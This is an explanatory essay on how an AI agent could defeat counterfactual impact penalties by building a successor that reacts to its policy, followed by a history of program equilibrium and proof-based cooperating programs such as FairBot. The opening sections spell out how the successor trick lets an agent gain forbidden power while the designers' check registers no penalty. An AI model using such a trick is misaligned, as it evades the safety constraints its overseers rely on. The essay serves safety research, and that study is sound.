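# How a successor that reads its creator's policy can defeat a counterfactual constraint

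## A rule about what an AI could have done, and a successor that watches

AI safety researchers have looked for rules that would keep a capable AI system from doing great damage even if nobody manages to teach it everything people value. Several of the proposed rules depend partly on what the system could have done, or on what would have happened if it had done nothing. Such a rule is called a counterfactual constraint, and it can fail when the system is able to build a second AI that observes how the first one behaves.

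### A robot, a helper and a red button

Suppose a robot moves across a grid, one square per turn, and its designers reward it once any robot reaches a blue button at the far end. There is also a red button, which stands for some power the designers would rather the robot did not acquire, so they penalize the robot whenever a move changes its ability to press the red button. They measure that ability by simulating how many turns the robot would take to reach the red button if it dropped everything else and headed there. For example, a move that cuts this number from eight to five would bring a penalty.

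The robot builds a helper from spare parts within reach and gives it a short program. If the first robot heads for the red button, the helper stands aside. Otherwise, the helper gets the blue button pressed by any means. The robot then switches the helper on and stops moving.

The designers run their simulation again. The simulated robot sets off for the red button, the simulated helper stands aside, and the trip still takes eight turns, so there is no fine. On the real floor, the robot sits still. The helper sees this and does what the fine was supposed to discourage. It can walk right up to the red button on its way to the blue one, and the first robot collects the reward.

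The simulation correctly showed that the helper would have stood aside if the robot had gone for the red button. The designers' mistake was to treat this as evidence about the actual case, in which the robot did not go for it.

The story simplifies an example from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). How much freedom the helper gets depends on how the designers define the fine. Under some versions it can do anything, while under others it still has to avoid pressing the red button. It also matters that the helper doesn't take orders. If it would obey when the robot shouted "press the red button", the simulated robot would shout, the helper would press the button sooner, and the fine would apply.

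### States, policies and values

Stating the problem exactly requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. The usual model is a Markov decision process. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews attempts to make AI systems change the world as little as possible. Like most of the literature, it represents this process with a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a discount factor.

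A state, s, is everything about the situation at one moment that matters for what comes next, for example that the robot is on the third square and the helper has no legs yet. An action, a, is one thing the agent can do in a state, such as stepping east. Doing nothing is also an action, called the noop and written ∅. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action.

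A policy, π, is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might face. "Always step towards the red button" is a policy, and it covers even squares the robot will never visit. A policy therefore contains more than the behaviour anyone sees, and the rest of the subject depends on that unseen part.

A reward function, R, assigns a number to what happens. For example, R could be 1 the first time a robot stands on the red button and 0 at all other times. The agent need not pursue this reward. In the red-button story, the robot pursues the reward for the blue button, and the designers use R only for measurement.

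The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 eight turns from now is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

The value V_R(s) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could get from state s if it pursued only R. For a robot eight squares from the red button, with no helper present, V_R(s) = γ⁸ ≈ 0.43. The action value Q_R(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and then pursues only R. If the robot waits one turn before setting off, Q_R(s,∅) = γ⁹ ≈ 0.39. If it first steps in the wrong direction, it loses that turn and another walking back, so the value is γ¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

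Both V and Q describe a hypothetical agent that has switched to pursuing R, which the robot in the story never does.

### Constraints that depend on what does not happen

"The red button is not pressed" is a rule about actual outcomes, so a complete recording of the episode would show whether the robot kept it. "The robot does not become able to press the red button quickly" also depends on how the robot, or a helper standing next to it, would have acted in situations that never came up. One robot could keep this rule and another break it even if their recordings matched frame by frame.

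A counterfactual constraint can be defined as a rule or penalty whose value depends on what would happen if the agent acted differently. The hypothetical can be active (what if the agent pursued R?) or idle (what if it had done nothing?), and many proposals use both.

A rule about what an agent could have done is much harder to check than one about what it did, but designers have reasons to write one. A rule against pressing a button is broken only when the button is pressed, which is too late if the result is irreversible. A rule about ability can take effect while the agent is still gathering the means. Designers who forbid bad outcomes one by one also have to think of them all, whereas a large jump in what an agent could achieve across many goals is a warning sign whichever goal it ends up serving. And as Naiff and Goel point out, the idea of "low impact" already contains a comparison,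 since an action has low impact if it made little difference to what would otherwise have happened. That comparison requires a default world, which nobody can observe.

Proposals of this type keep appearing. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds an agent that is meant to accept correction and shutdown from five separate objectives in strict order of priority. One of the five is a penalty on changes in a set of auxiliary goals, such as keeping the off switch within reach. The penalty compares how those goals stand after the agent's move with how they would stand if it had done nothing. In this model, doing nothing isn't an action the agent can take and is used only in the calculation. Nayebi also adopts an older requirement that any agents the system builds must respect shutdown commands, which suggests that Nayebi did not expect the penalty alone to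 carry over to them.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a separate problem with counterfactuals that is easily confused with this one. An agent has to choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, and it knows its own workings well enough to predict its choice. If it is certain to take the five, then taking the ten has probability zero, and calculating what it would get by taking the ten means dividing zero by zero. For such an agent, it is unclear what the hypothetical means. The red-button check avoids this problem because the designers put a different policy into the simulated robot, run it, and read off a definite number. The helper still defeats the check, so a better theory of counterfactuals would not by itself solve the problem.

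### The successor as a function

The creator, A, is the agent under the constraint, and the successor, SA, is the agent it builds. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on goals that allow for later correction, distinguishes sub-agents, which work for an agent, from successor agents, which take over from it, and calls both "secondary agents". Armstrong and others who write about impact penalties say "subagent". The argument is the same in each case, so "successor" covers them all here.

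What makes the helper in the story special is that its policy depends on the creator's. If the creator follows π, the successor follows σ(π), where σ is a function from policies to policies. Write π_R for "go for the red button" and π_wait for "sit still". The helper's program then amounts to this:

- σ(π_R) = stand aside
- σ(π) = get the blue button pressed by any means, for every other π, including π_wait

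The designers' check evaluates the pair π_R and σ(π_R), but the pair on the real floor is π_wait and σ(π_wait). The creator wrote σ, so it chose both of the successor's policies and can make them different.

Suppose instead that σ is constant, so the helper behaves the same way whatever the robot does. The simulated helper then behaves as the real one does, so the check at least tests the helper that exists. This doesn't guarantee safety, because a penalty that measures only the robot's own abilities can still miss the helper's. But the designers can hope to learn about a helper with constant σ by simulating it, which they can't hope to do with a successor that reads its creator's policy.

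From the creator's point of view, the successor is part of the environment, and σ violates an assumption that reinforcement learning normally makes implicitly. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes this assumption as stationarity, meaning that transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and says the model suits an environment with a single agent. If the successor reads the creator's policy, the same action in the same state can lead to two different futures, depending on what the creator would go on to do. Q_R(s,a) measures only the value of the future in which the creator pursues R from then on.

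Decision theorists know this structure from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box or leaves it empty depending on what it predicts the chooser will do. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learning agents in such settings in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), they found that agents that learn by estimating the values of actions can settle on a policy only if it is ratifiable (roughly, still the best choice once the environment has responded to it), and may never reach the optimal one. This is a problem for the learner, whereas in the red-button case the learner is fine and the problem is the designers', because they rely on V and Q as instruments.

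### How the successor could know

All this assumes that the successor can tell which policy its creator follows. In a companion post of February 2020, *In theory*, Armstrong lists as an assumption that the creator can make its policy visible to the successor. The successor might learn the policy in several ways.

The creator might build knowledge of its policy into the successor. It knows its own plans when it writes the successor's program, and it can include a copy of its decision procedure. Or the successor might read the creator's code while both are running, which the creator has every reason to allow. A successor with no inside knowledge might just watch the creator's first moves.

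Readers of Armstrong's illustrated post questioned this. One thought it was circular, because which moves count as pursuing the red button efficiently depends on what the helper will do, which in turn depends on whether the robot is pursuing the button efficiently. Armstrong answered that the robot can work out the helper's reactions because it programmed the helper, and that the helper can run the same calculation to see whether the robot is doing its best. A simpler answer came later in the exchange and seems better. The robot could wire the helper to get out of the way if the robot starts moving. The best way to reach the red button is then clearly to go to it rather than sit still, and the helper doesn't need to "know" anything.

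Another reader objected that mind-reading breaks the usual formal separation between an agent and its environment. It does, but that is a problem with the formalism. Demski and Garrabrant compare the agent in standard theory to someone playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside. A real AI system runs on hardware in the same world as everything else, and another program may well be able to inspect it.

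A successor that watches its creator has to wait for the creator to move, and it learns only what the creator does in situations that arise. The standard theory still covers this case, because one can count the creator's past moves as part of the state. A successor that reads its creator's code can respond before the creator has moved, and it can respond to what the creator would do in situations that never arise.

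AI products already start other agents, though they pass along little. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context and receives only a written prompt from its parent. A variant called a fork inherits the parent's whole conversation, but this is a record of what the parent has done so far, which falls well short of a policy.

"Robust delegation" is Demski and Garrabrant's name for the problem of building a more intelligent successor that will not turn its intelligence against its maker. In the red-button case, the creator can trust its successor because they want the same thing, and it is the people who wrote the penalty who lose.

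### Two uses of a phrase

In July 2020, Armstrong used the term "counterfactual constraint" for something narrower, an agent's restriction of its own hypothetical future actions. In his example, a robot starts seven squares from a red button and has the goal of reaching a blue one. The direct route takes eight steps but passes within three squares of the red button, which brings penalties. A detour takes 46 steps. If the robot first blocks itself from moving south, towards the red button, for more than thirty turns, it incurs one penalty at the outset for the access it has given up, then takes the direct route without further penalty. The block doesn't hinder the robot because it never intended to go south. In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), he added that removing an action from the robot's repertoire is almost the same as putting the robot into a state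 where the action no longer works.

In that usage, the agent imposes the constraint on itself to avoid a penalty, whereas in the wider sense defined above, the designers impose the constraint, and the penalty is that constraint. The two are closely related because a successor that reacts to its creator's policy also changes what the creator could do in cases that will not occur. Armstrong regarded such a successor as an especially clear version of the same trick, with much finer control over the restrictions.

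Designers could try two quick fixes. The first is to return to rules about actual outcomes. σ gains nothing against such rules because only what actually happens counts, but designers would lose the early warning that made them want a rule about abilities. The second is to forbid the agent to build successors, which requires defining what counts as building one. *Corrigibility Transformation* penalises the creation of certain agents, but it assumes a known set of actions that create them and does not give a general definition. Computer scientists and game theorists had been studying programs that act on each other's source code since the 1980s, for reasons unconnected with impact penalties. In February 2020, Armstrong gave a construction in which the creator loses nothing by building the successor. The remaining question is whether anyone can write a constraint that still depends on what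 an agent could do and that no choice of σ will defeat.

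## 1984–2010: programs that act on each other's source code

Research on programs that read each other's code grew out of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each choose sensibly end up worse off than they needed to be. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later gave it its name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

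### Why defection dominates

Each player either cooperates or defects, once, without seeing what the other does. In Tennenholtz (2004), *Program Equilibrium*, the players are two programmers deciding whether to open their private disk space to the public. Both gain if both open it, but each would most like to use the other's space and keep their own closed. Let the payoffs be these, with the row player's first:

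| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so game theorists say that it dominates. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) makes this plain by splitting the payoffs. Cooperating gives the other player 2 and oneself nothing, while defecting gives oneself 1 and the other player nothing. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Each player gets 1 there, though both would get 2 if they both cooperated.

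Both comparisons in this argument change one player's action and hold the other's fixed. That is reasonable when the players choose separately, but Howard (1988) retells an argument that tries to avoid this assumption. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. The row player reasons that the column player is equally rational and in the same position, so they will both make the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Defecting would then give each player 1 and cooperating would give each 2, so the row player should cooperate.

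Nothing connects the two students, so if one makes a mistake, the other's answer stays the same. A player who expects a twin to cooperate can still collect 3 by defecting. For the argument to work, one player's decision must be able to change the other's, and access to source code makes this possible.

### Cooperate with copies

Suppose each player submits a computer program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action. Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 both found that the following program changes the game, and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004 came back to it:

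*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's early work on computer design, in which a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. CliqueBot uses both roles when it carries out an instruction to compare its own file with the other program's.

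A program can check for its own text without containing a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Tennenholtz gives every program a built-in way to refer to its own file. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, points out that this is unnecessary, since programmers know how to write quines, programs that reproduce their own source code without receiving it as input.

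To define the new game exactly, write p₁(p₂) for the action that player 1's program chooses after reading player 2's, and p₂(p₁) for the reverse. If u₁ is player 1's payoff in the original game, then player 1's payoff from the pair of programs is

U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

and U₂ has the same form. A pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if no other program p₁′ gives U₁(p₁′, p₂) > U₁(p₁, p₂), and no other program p₂′ gives U₂(p₁, p₂′) > U₂(p₁, p₂). In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs. The definition makes sense only if every program stops and names an action whatever it reads, so Tennenholtz uses a language without loops.

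Two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium. Each finds its own text in the other's file and cooperates, so each player gets 2. Now suppose player 1 submits anything else. Player 2's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, which leaves player 1 with 1 for defecting or 0 for cooperating. A deviation therefore pays at most 1 instead of 2. With only three programs to choose from, the row player's payoffs are:

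| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. If both players submit "always defect", neither gains by switching, since the other program defects whatever code it reads. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomizes survives when each player submits a program that always takes that player's equilibrium action. Access to source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Barasz and colleagues note that Ken Binmore, who also in the 1980s considered players who exchange their code before a game, still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's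 Dilemma.

### What a threat in the code can sustain

CliqueBot is a threat attached to an agreement, and the same design works for other agreements and other games. How far it goes depends on how badly one player can punish the other. Let v₁ be the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1, when player 2 picks a strategy (possibly a random one) to hurt player 1 and player 1 replies as well as possible:

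v₁ = min over s₂ of max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, s₂).

v₂ is defined the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both values are 1, because the worst a player can do to the other is defect, and the best reply is to defect too. Tennenholtz's folk theorem, in the two-player case, covers the payoffs x₁ and x₂ that the players would get from a pair of strategies s₁ and s₂, each possibly random but chosen independently. By the theorem, some program equilibrium gives them these payoffs if and only if x₁ ≥ v₁ and x₂ ≥ v₂.

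For the proof, let m₁ be the strategy with which player 1 holds player 2 down to v₂, and m₂ the strategy with which player 2 holds player 1 down to v₁. Both players submit one and the same text:

- If the other program is identical to this one, play s₁ as player 1 and s₂ as player 2.
- If it is different, play m₁ as player 1 and m₂ as player 2.

When both players submit this program, they play s₁ and s₂ and receive x₁ and x₂. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program plays m₂, and player 1 gets at most v₁, which is no more than x₁. The same holds for player 2, so neither gains by deviating. Conversely, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a (possibly random) strategy that guarantees an average of at least v₁ for player 1 or v₂ for player 2, whatever the other does. A program can play this strategy and ignore the other's code, so no equilibrium gives either player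 less.

Economists already had a folk theorem of this kind for games that the same players repeat indefinitely, where players can punish cheating in later rounds. Here the punishment happens in the same single round as the offence, because the punishing program has read the offending one before either acts.

The theorem also covers some unequal outcomes. Suppose player 1 always cooperates while player 2 cooperates with probability 2/3. Player 1 then averages 4/3 and player 2 averages 7/3. Player 1 has no reason to deviate, because any other program would get it at most 1. Player 2 could lower the probability to 1/2, which would leave player 1 with exactly 1 and player 2 with 2.5, and the pair of programs would still be an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues consider the large number of equilibria a drawback of full transparency, because the players have to settle on one of them, and in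 some games the new ones are much worse for everybody than the equilibria of the original game.

### Devices that respond to devices

Promises that depend on another's behaviour can easily be circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Similarly, if one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. If both commit to matching, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy the commitments, which don't determine which of the two occurs.

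Their remedy is to let a commitment depend on the other player's commitment, but never on the action that results from it. Each player i picks a device dᵢ, which could be a program, a contract or a hired lawyer. Each device has a response function that gives an action for every device the other player might pick. Each player's action is their device's response to the other player's device, so both actions always exist. For the shops, an advertisement becomes a posted price plus a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to undercut the competitor's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

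Kalai and colleagues apply this to a divorce with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, so both spouses can hire one and cooperate. The lawyers only have to recognise a type of lawyer, which is easier than recognising an identical text. Either spouse can also appear without a lawyer. The other spouse's lawyer then knows that there is no opposing lawyer but cannot react to what the unrepresented spouse does. Kalai and colleagues call a set of commitment devices, such as these lawyers, voluntary if it includes this option.

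Their theorem goes further than Tennenholtz's because it includes outcomes that require the players to coordinate their randomness. In one game, for example, two players each get 2 if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. For each to average 5, exactly one must fight, and each must be equally likely to be the one who does. If they randomize separately, they sometimes both fight or both give way, and each can average at most 3⅛ when they fight with the same probability.

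To coordinate without a referee, each player submits a number between 0 and 1 together with the agreement. The devices add the numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If the result is below ½, player 1 fights, and otherwise player 2 does. If one player picks a number uniformly at random, the result is also uniformly random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. A player who submits a different agreement triggers the fallback, in which both fight and get 2. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any finite two-player game, a single voluntary set of devices can reach every average payoff available through a shared lottery, provided neither player falls below the punishment level. In general, that set has to be infinite.

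### Sending someone whose contract others can see

Economists had been studying the same problem with people instead of programs. An owner hires a manager, or a client hires a negotiator, and a rival reacts to the terms of employment. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer makes either a low offer, which would give the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The proposer knows that a responder who bargains in person will accept the low offer, since $1 is better than nothing.

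Now the responder hires a negotiator and shows the proposer the contract, which pays the negotiator only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. The proposer expects the negotiator to refuse a low offer, and so makes the high one. The responder receives $5 minus the cost of the negotiator, which is more than $1 if that cost is below $4. The responder gains because the proposer knows the negotiator would refuse a low offer, even though no low offer is made.

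Visible contracts can also hurt everyone who uses them. Suppose two identical firms each earn a profit per unit of 30 minus their combined output. If the owners run the firms themselves, each produces 10 units and earns 100. If one owner visibly rewards a manager for volume, so that the firm will produce 15 units, the rival does best to cut back to 7.5, and the first owner's profit rises to 112.5. But the other owner has the same incentive. *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, by Polo and Tedeschi, gives an equilibrium formula for contracts based on a firm's own revenue and costs. In this example, the formula implies that each firm produces 12 units and earns only 72.

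The owners can escape this trap if a manager's pay can also depend on the rival's profit. According to Polo and Tedeschi's analysis, they can then sustain any outcome above their punishment levels, including 7.5 units each, which earns each owner 112.5. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai's *Observable Contracts* (1991) had already shown that when everyone knows the contracts, delegation can make any Pareto optimal outcome (one where nobody can do better without making somebody else worse off) the unique equilibrium.

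According to Katz (1991), *Game-Playing Agents*, a contract that the rival cannot see does not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that the agent values income and effort as the principal does. Polo and Tedeschi explain why by considering secret changes to a contract. A rival cannot react to a change it cannot see, so the principal works out the benefit of the change with the rival's action held constant. Players reason the same way in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, so the outcomes are the same.

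Katz also found exceptions. When the conditions fail, as he expects they usually will, terms that an employer writes only to motivate an agent or to share risk can commit the agent as a side effect. Koçkesen and Ok add another exception, for cases where the rival can't read the contract but can see that there is an agent. In their bargaining example, a proposer who faces a negotiator with an unknown contract can make a high offer and be sure of $1, or make a low offer and get $5 if the contract is weak, meaning that it lets the negotiator accept. The low offer is better if the chance of a weak contract is above one in five. In some equilibria the other side therefore hires no negotiator, because the proposer would assume a weak contract. In others it hires a tough negotiator and gets the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok find only the second kind reasonable, since nobody would pay a negotiator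 to accept what they would have accepted themselves. I find this persuasive for people who pay real fees, but less so where starting an agent costs almost nothing.

### What "all else equal" can still mean

When two players have both submitted CliqueBot, one of them might think, "If I had defected, and all else had been equal, I would have got 3." No program could have produced that outcome, because any program that defects against CliqueBot has a different text from CliqueBot, so CliqueBot defects too. A player facing CliqueBot can reach only mutual cooperation, mutual defection or lone cooperation, with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0. The argument for defecting relied on lone defection, which is impossible against CliqueBot.

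A player can still ask what would happen if it submitted a different program while the other player's program stayed the same. Program equilibrium is defined by this comparison, which always has a definite answer. Kalai and colleagues likewise have each player choose a device in light of how the other's device would respond to the alternatives. But a player can generally no longer hold the other's action fixed, because that action depends on what the other's program reads. If the other's program ignores its input, holding the program fixed also holds the action fixed, and the old reasoning is sound.

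The same goes for a creator and a successor that reads its policy. In the red-button story, the designers want to know how fast the robot could reach the red button given how the helper actually behaves. That would combine π_R, the policy of heading for the button, with σ(π_wait), the helper's behaviour when the robot sits still. Like lone defection against CliqueBot, this combination cannot occur. The designers can simulate it by holding the helper's behaviour fixed while they swap the robot's policy, but the result describes a helper that doesn't exist.

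The creator also has more freedom than the players in a program game. Two programmers with separate interests can sustain only agreements that leave both above their punishment levels. A creator that writes its successor's program needs no agreement and can choose any σ it can write. Katz's result suggests that a designer might intervene by limiting what the successor learns about its creator's policy, since a successor that learns nothing about the policy can't respond to it. Much later, researchers took up partial transparency, which includes the question of how much a successor must learn before it can respond.

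### One changed comment

CliqueBot compares the text of programs, whereas σ was defined as a function of policies. Two programs with different text can behave identically in every situation. Suppose both players want to cooperate and submit CliqueBot, but one adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips. The files no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 2.

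Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but somebody would have to write that list in advance, and the program would contain nothing about why those texts are safe. Oesterheld checked CliqueBot against four other programs that each cooperated with their own copies, and it defected against all four. The programs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem rely on the same text comparison, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call those equilibria "very brittle".

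People who can talk beforehand may be able to cope with the need for an exact match. Kalai and colleagues describe a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of possible contracts, where the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They will probably succeed if they can discuss which one to sign. Matching is even easier for a creator, which can give its successor the exact text to look for, although a creator that keeps learning afterwards will soon stop matching that text. Programs written by strangers have no such help, so researchers needed a way to test what the other program would do. From 2013 they built programs that search for a proof of the other program's behaviour or simulate it.

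## 2013–2019: agents that cooperate on the strength of a proof or a simulation

CliqueBot compares the other program's text with its own and never works out what the other program will do. An obvious improvement is to run the other program and copy its action, but two programs that both do this never finish, because each run starts another. At an April 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley, Barasz and colleagues instead developed programs that look for proofs about each other.

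### FairBot and the box

Their basic program, FairBot, follows this rule:

*If there is a proof that the other program cooperates with this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can express claims about programs because a program's text can stand for a number, and each step of a run is then a calculation. Proofs are texts too, so PA also contains sentences about what PA can prove. For any sentence p, the sentence □p ("box p") means "p has a proof in PA". Provability logic is the study of this box, and it rests on three rules:

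- If PA proves p, then PA also proves □p, since it can check the proof line by line.
- PA proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q), since joining a proof of "if p then q" to a proof of p gives a proof of q.
- PA proves □p → □□p, which is the first rule stated inside PA.

It is tempting to add □p → p, meaning that whatever has a proof is true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that PA cannot prove this for every p. In words, PA can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" only when it can already prove p. In symbols:

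if PA ⊢ □p → p, then PA ⊢ p,

where ⊢ means "proves". Take p to be "0 = 1". Then □p → p amounts to "0 = 1 has no proof", which says that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Suppose two FairBots, possibly written by different people, play each other. Let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first".

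1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. So PA proves that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

The proof exists, so both programs find it and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate, and if PA proves only true statements, that program does.

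### Why this is not circular

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two FairBots would do. Around 95% predicted that the search for a proof would run out, which would make both programs defect. A proof that the first program cooperates seems to require a proof that the second does, which would require another proof about the first, and so on without end.

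The proof of Löb's theorem avoids this regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let p be "both FairBots cooperate". Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then p", in symbols Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → p).

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then "□Ψ → p" has one too, because it is equivalent to Ψ. By the third rule, □Ψ also has a proof. Joining the two gives a proof of p. So □Ψ → □p.
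2. FairBots cooperate if there is a proof that they will, so □p → p. Together with step 1, this gives □Ψ → p.
3. But "□Ψ → p" is equivalent to Ψ, so the argument up to here is a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true, and step 2 gives p.

The argument assumes only □p → p, which follows from the FairBots' code. It does not assume p, so it is not circular. It is also a finite text that anyone can check.

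The argument favours cooperation because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation. Critch and colleagues call the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Later work calls them DupocBot and CupodBot. Two CupodBots defect against each other if the limit is large enough, even though CupodBot seems the nicer of the two because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. If p is "both CupodBots defect", then □p → p again follows from the code, and Löb's theorem gives p.

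### One outcome for each pair

If two players each commit to matching the other's action, they could both cooperate or both defect, because A ↔ B has two solutions. FairBot removes this ambiguity by cooperating if and only if it can prove that the other player cooperates. Two FairBots therefore satisfy A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, where □ means "it is provable that", and these formulas have only one solution.

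Barasz and colleagues generalize this to a class of programs they call modal agents. A program X is a modal agent if, for every opponent Z, its decision has the form

X cooperates with Z ↔ φ(Z cooperates with X, Z cooperates with Y₁, …, Z cooperates with Yₙ),

where Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents, and φ is a formula built from boxes and words such as "and", "or" and "not". Every statement about Z must be inside a box, so X acts only on what it can or cannot prove about Z. For FairBot, the formula is just □(Z cooperates with X).

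When two modal agents meet, substituting one formula into the other gives an equation of the form p ↔ φ(p), where p is "X cooperates with Y" and occurs only inside boxes in φ(p). For two FairBots, the equation is p ↔ □□p. By the modal fixed-point theorem, such an equation has a solution that does not contain p, and a companion theorem shows that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Each pair of modal agents therefore has exactly one outcome.

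A computer can find that outcome without searching for any proofs. The method, Kripke semantics, evaluates the formulas level by level. At level 0, every boxed statement counts as true. At each later level, a boxed statement counts as true if the statement inside the box was true at all lower levels. The values stop changing after finitely many levels, and the final value is what the program does. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checked their results by computer. Here are three matches, with C for cooperate and D for defect, and with no limit on proof length:

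| Action of the first program | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| CupodBot against CupodBot | D | D | D |

FairBot plays C against DefectBot at level 0, even though DefectBot always defects, because level 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent. In that case everything has a proof, including "DefectBot cooperates". PA can't rule out its own inconsistency, by Gödel's theorem.

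Modal agents also solve the problem of the changed comment. Barasz and colleagues prove that every modal agent treats two programs alike if PA can prove that the programs always behave alike. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some FairBots that search for proofs from different axioms. A modal agent resembles σ in this respect, because σ responds to the creator's policy and not to its text.

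### PrudentBot checks a match that nobody plays

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever it reads. FairBot gets 2 from this match and could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and argue the point with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, so one can describe it as a CooperateBot, but nobody thinks the person should return the favour by infecting people.

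Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the other program defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs it because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search for a proof fails. Proving that the search fails means proving that there is a sentence PA doesn't prove. That would show that PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. In the level-by-level calculation, moving to PA+1 means ignoring level 0, where FairBot appeared to cooperate with DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect even against copies of itself.

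The outcomes are as follows, with the row program's action first:

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| **PrudentBot** | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, D |
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| **DefectBot** | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D |

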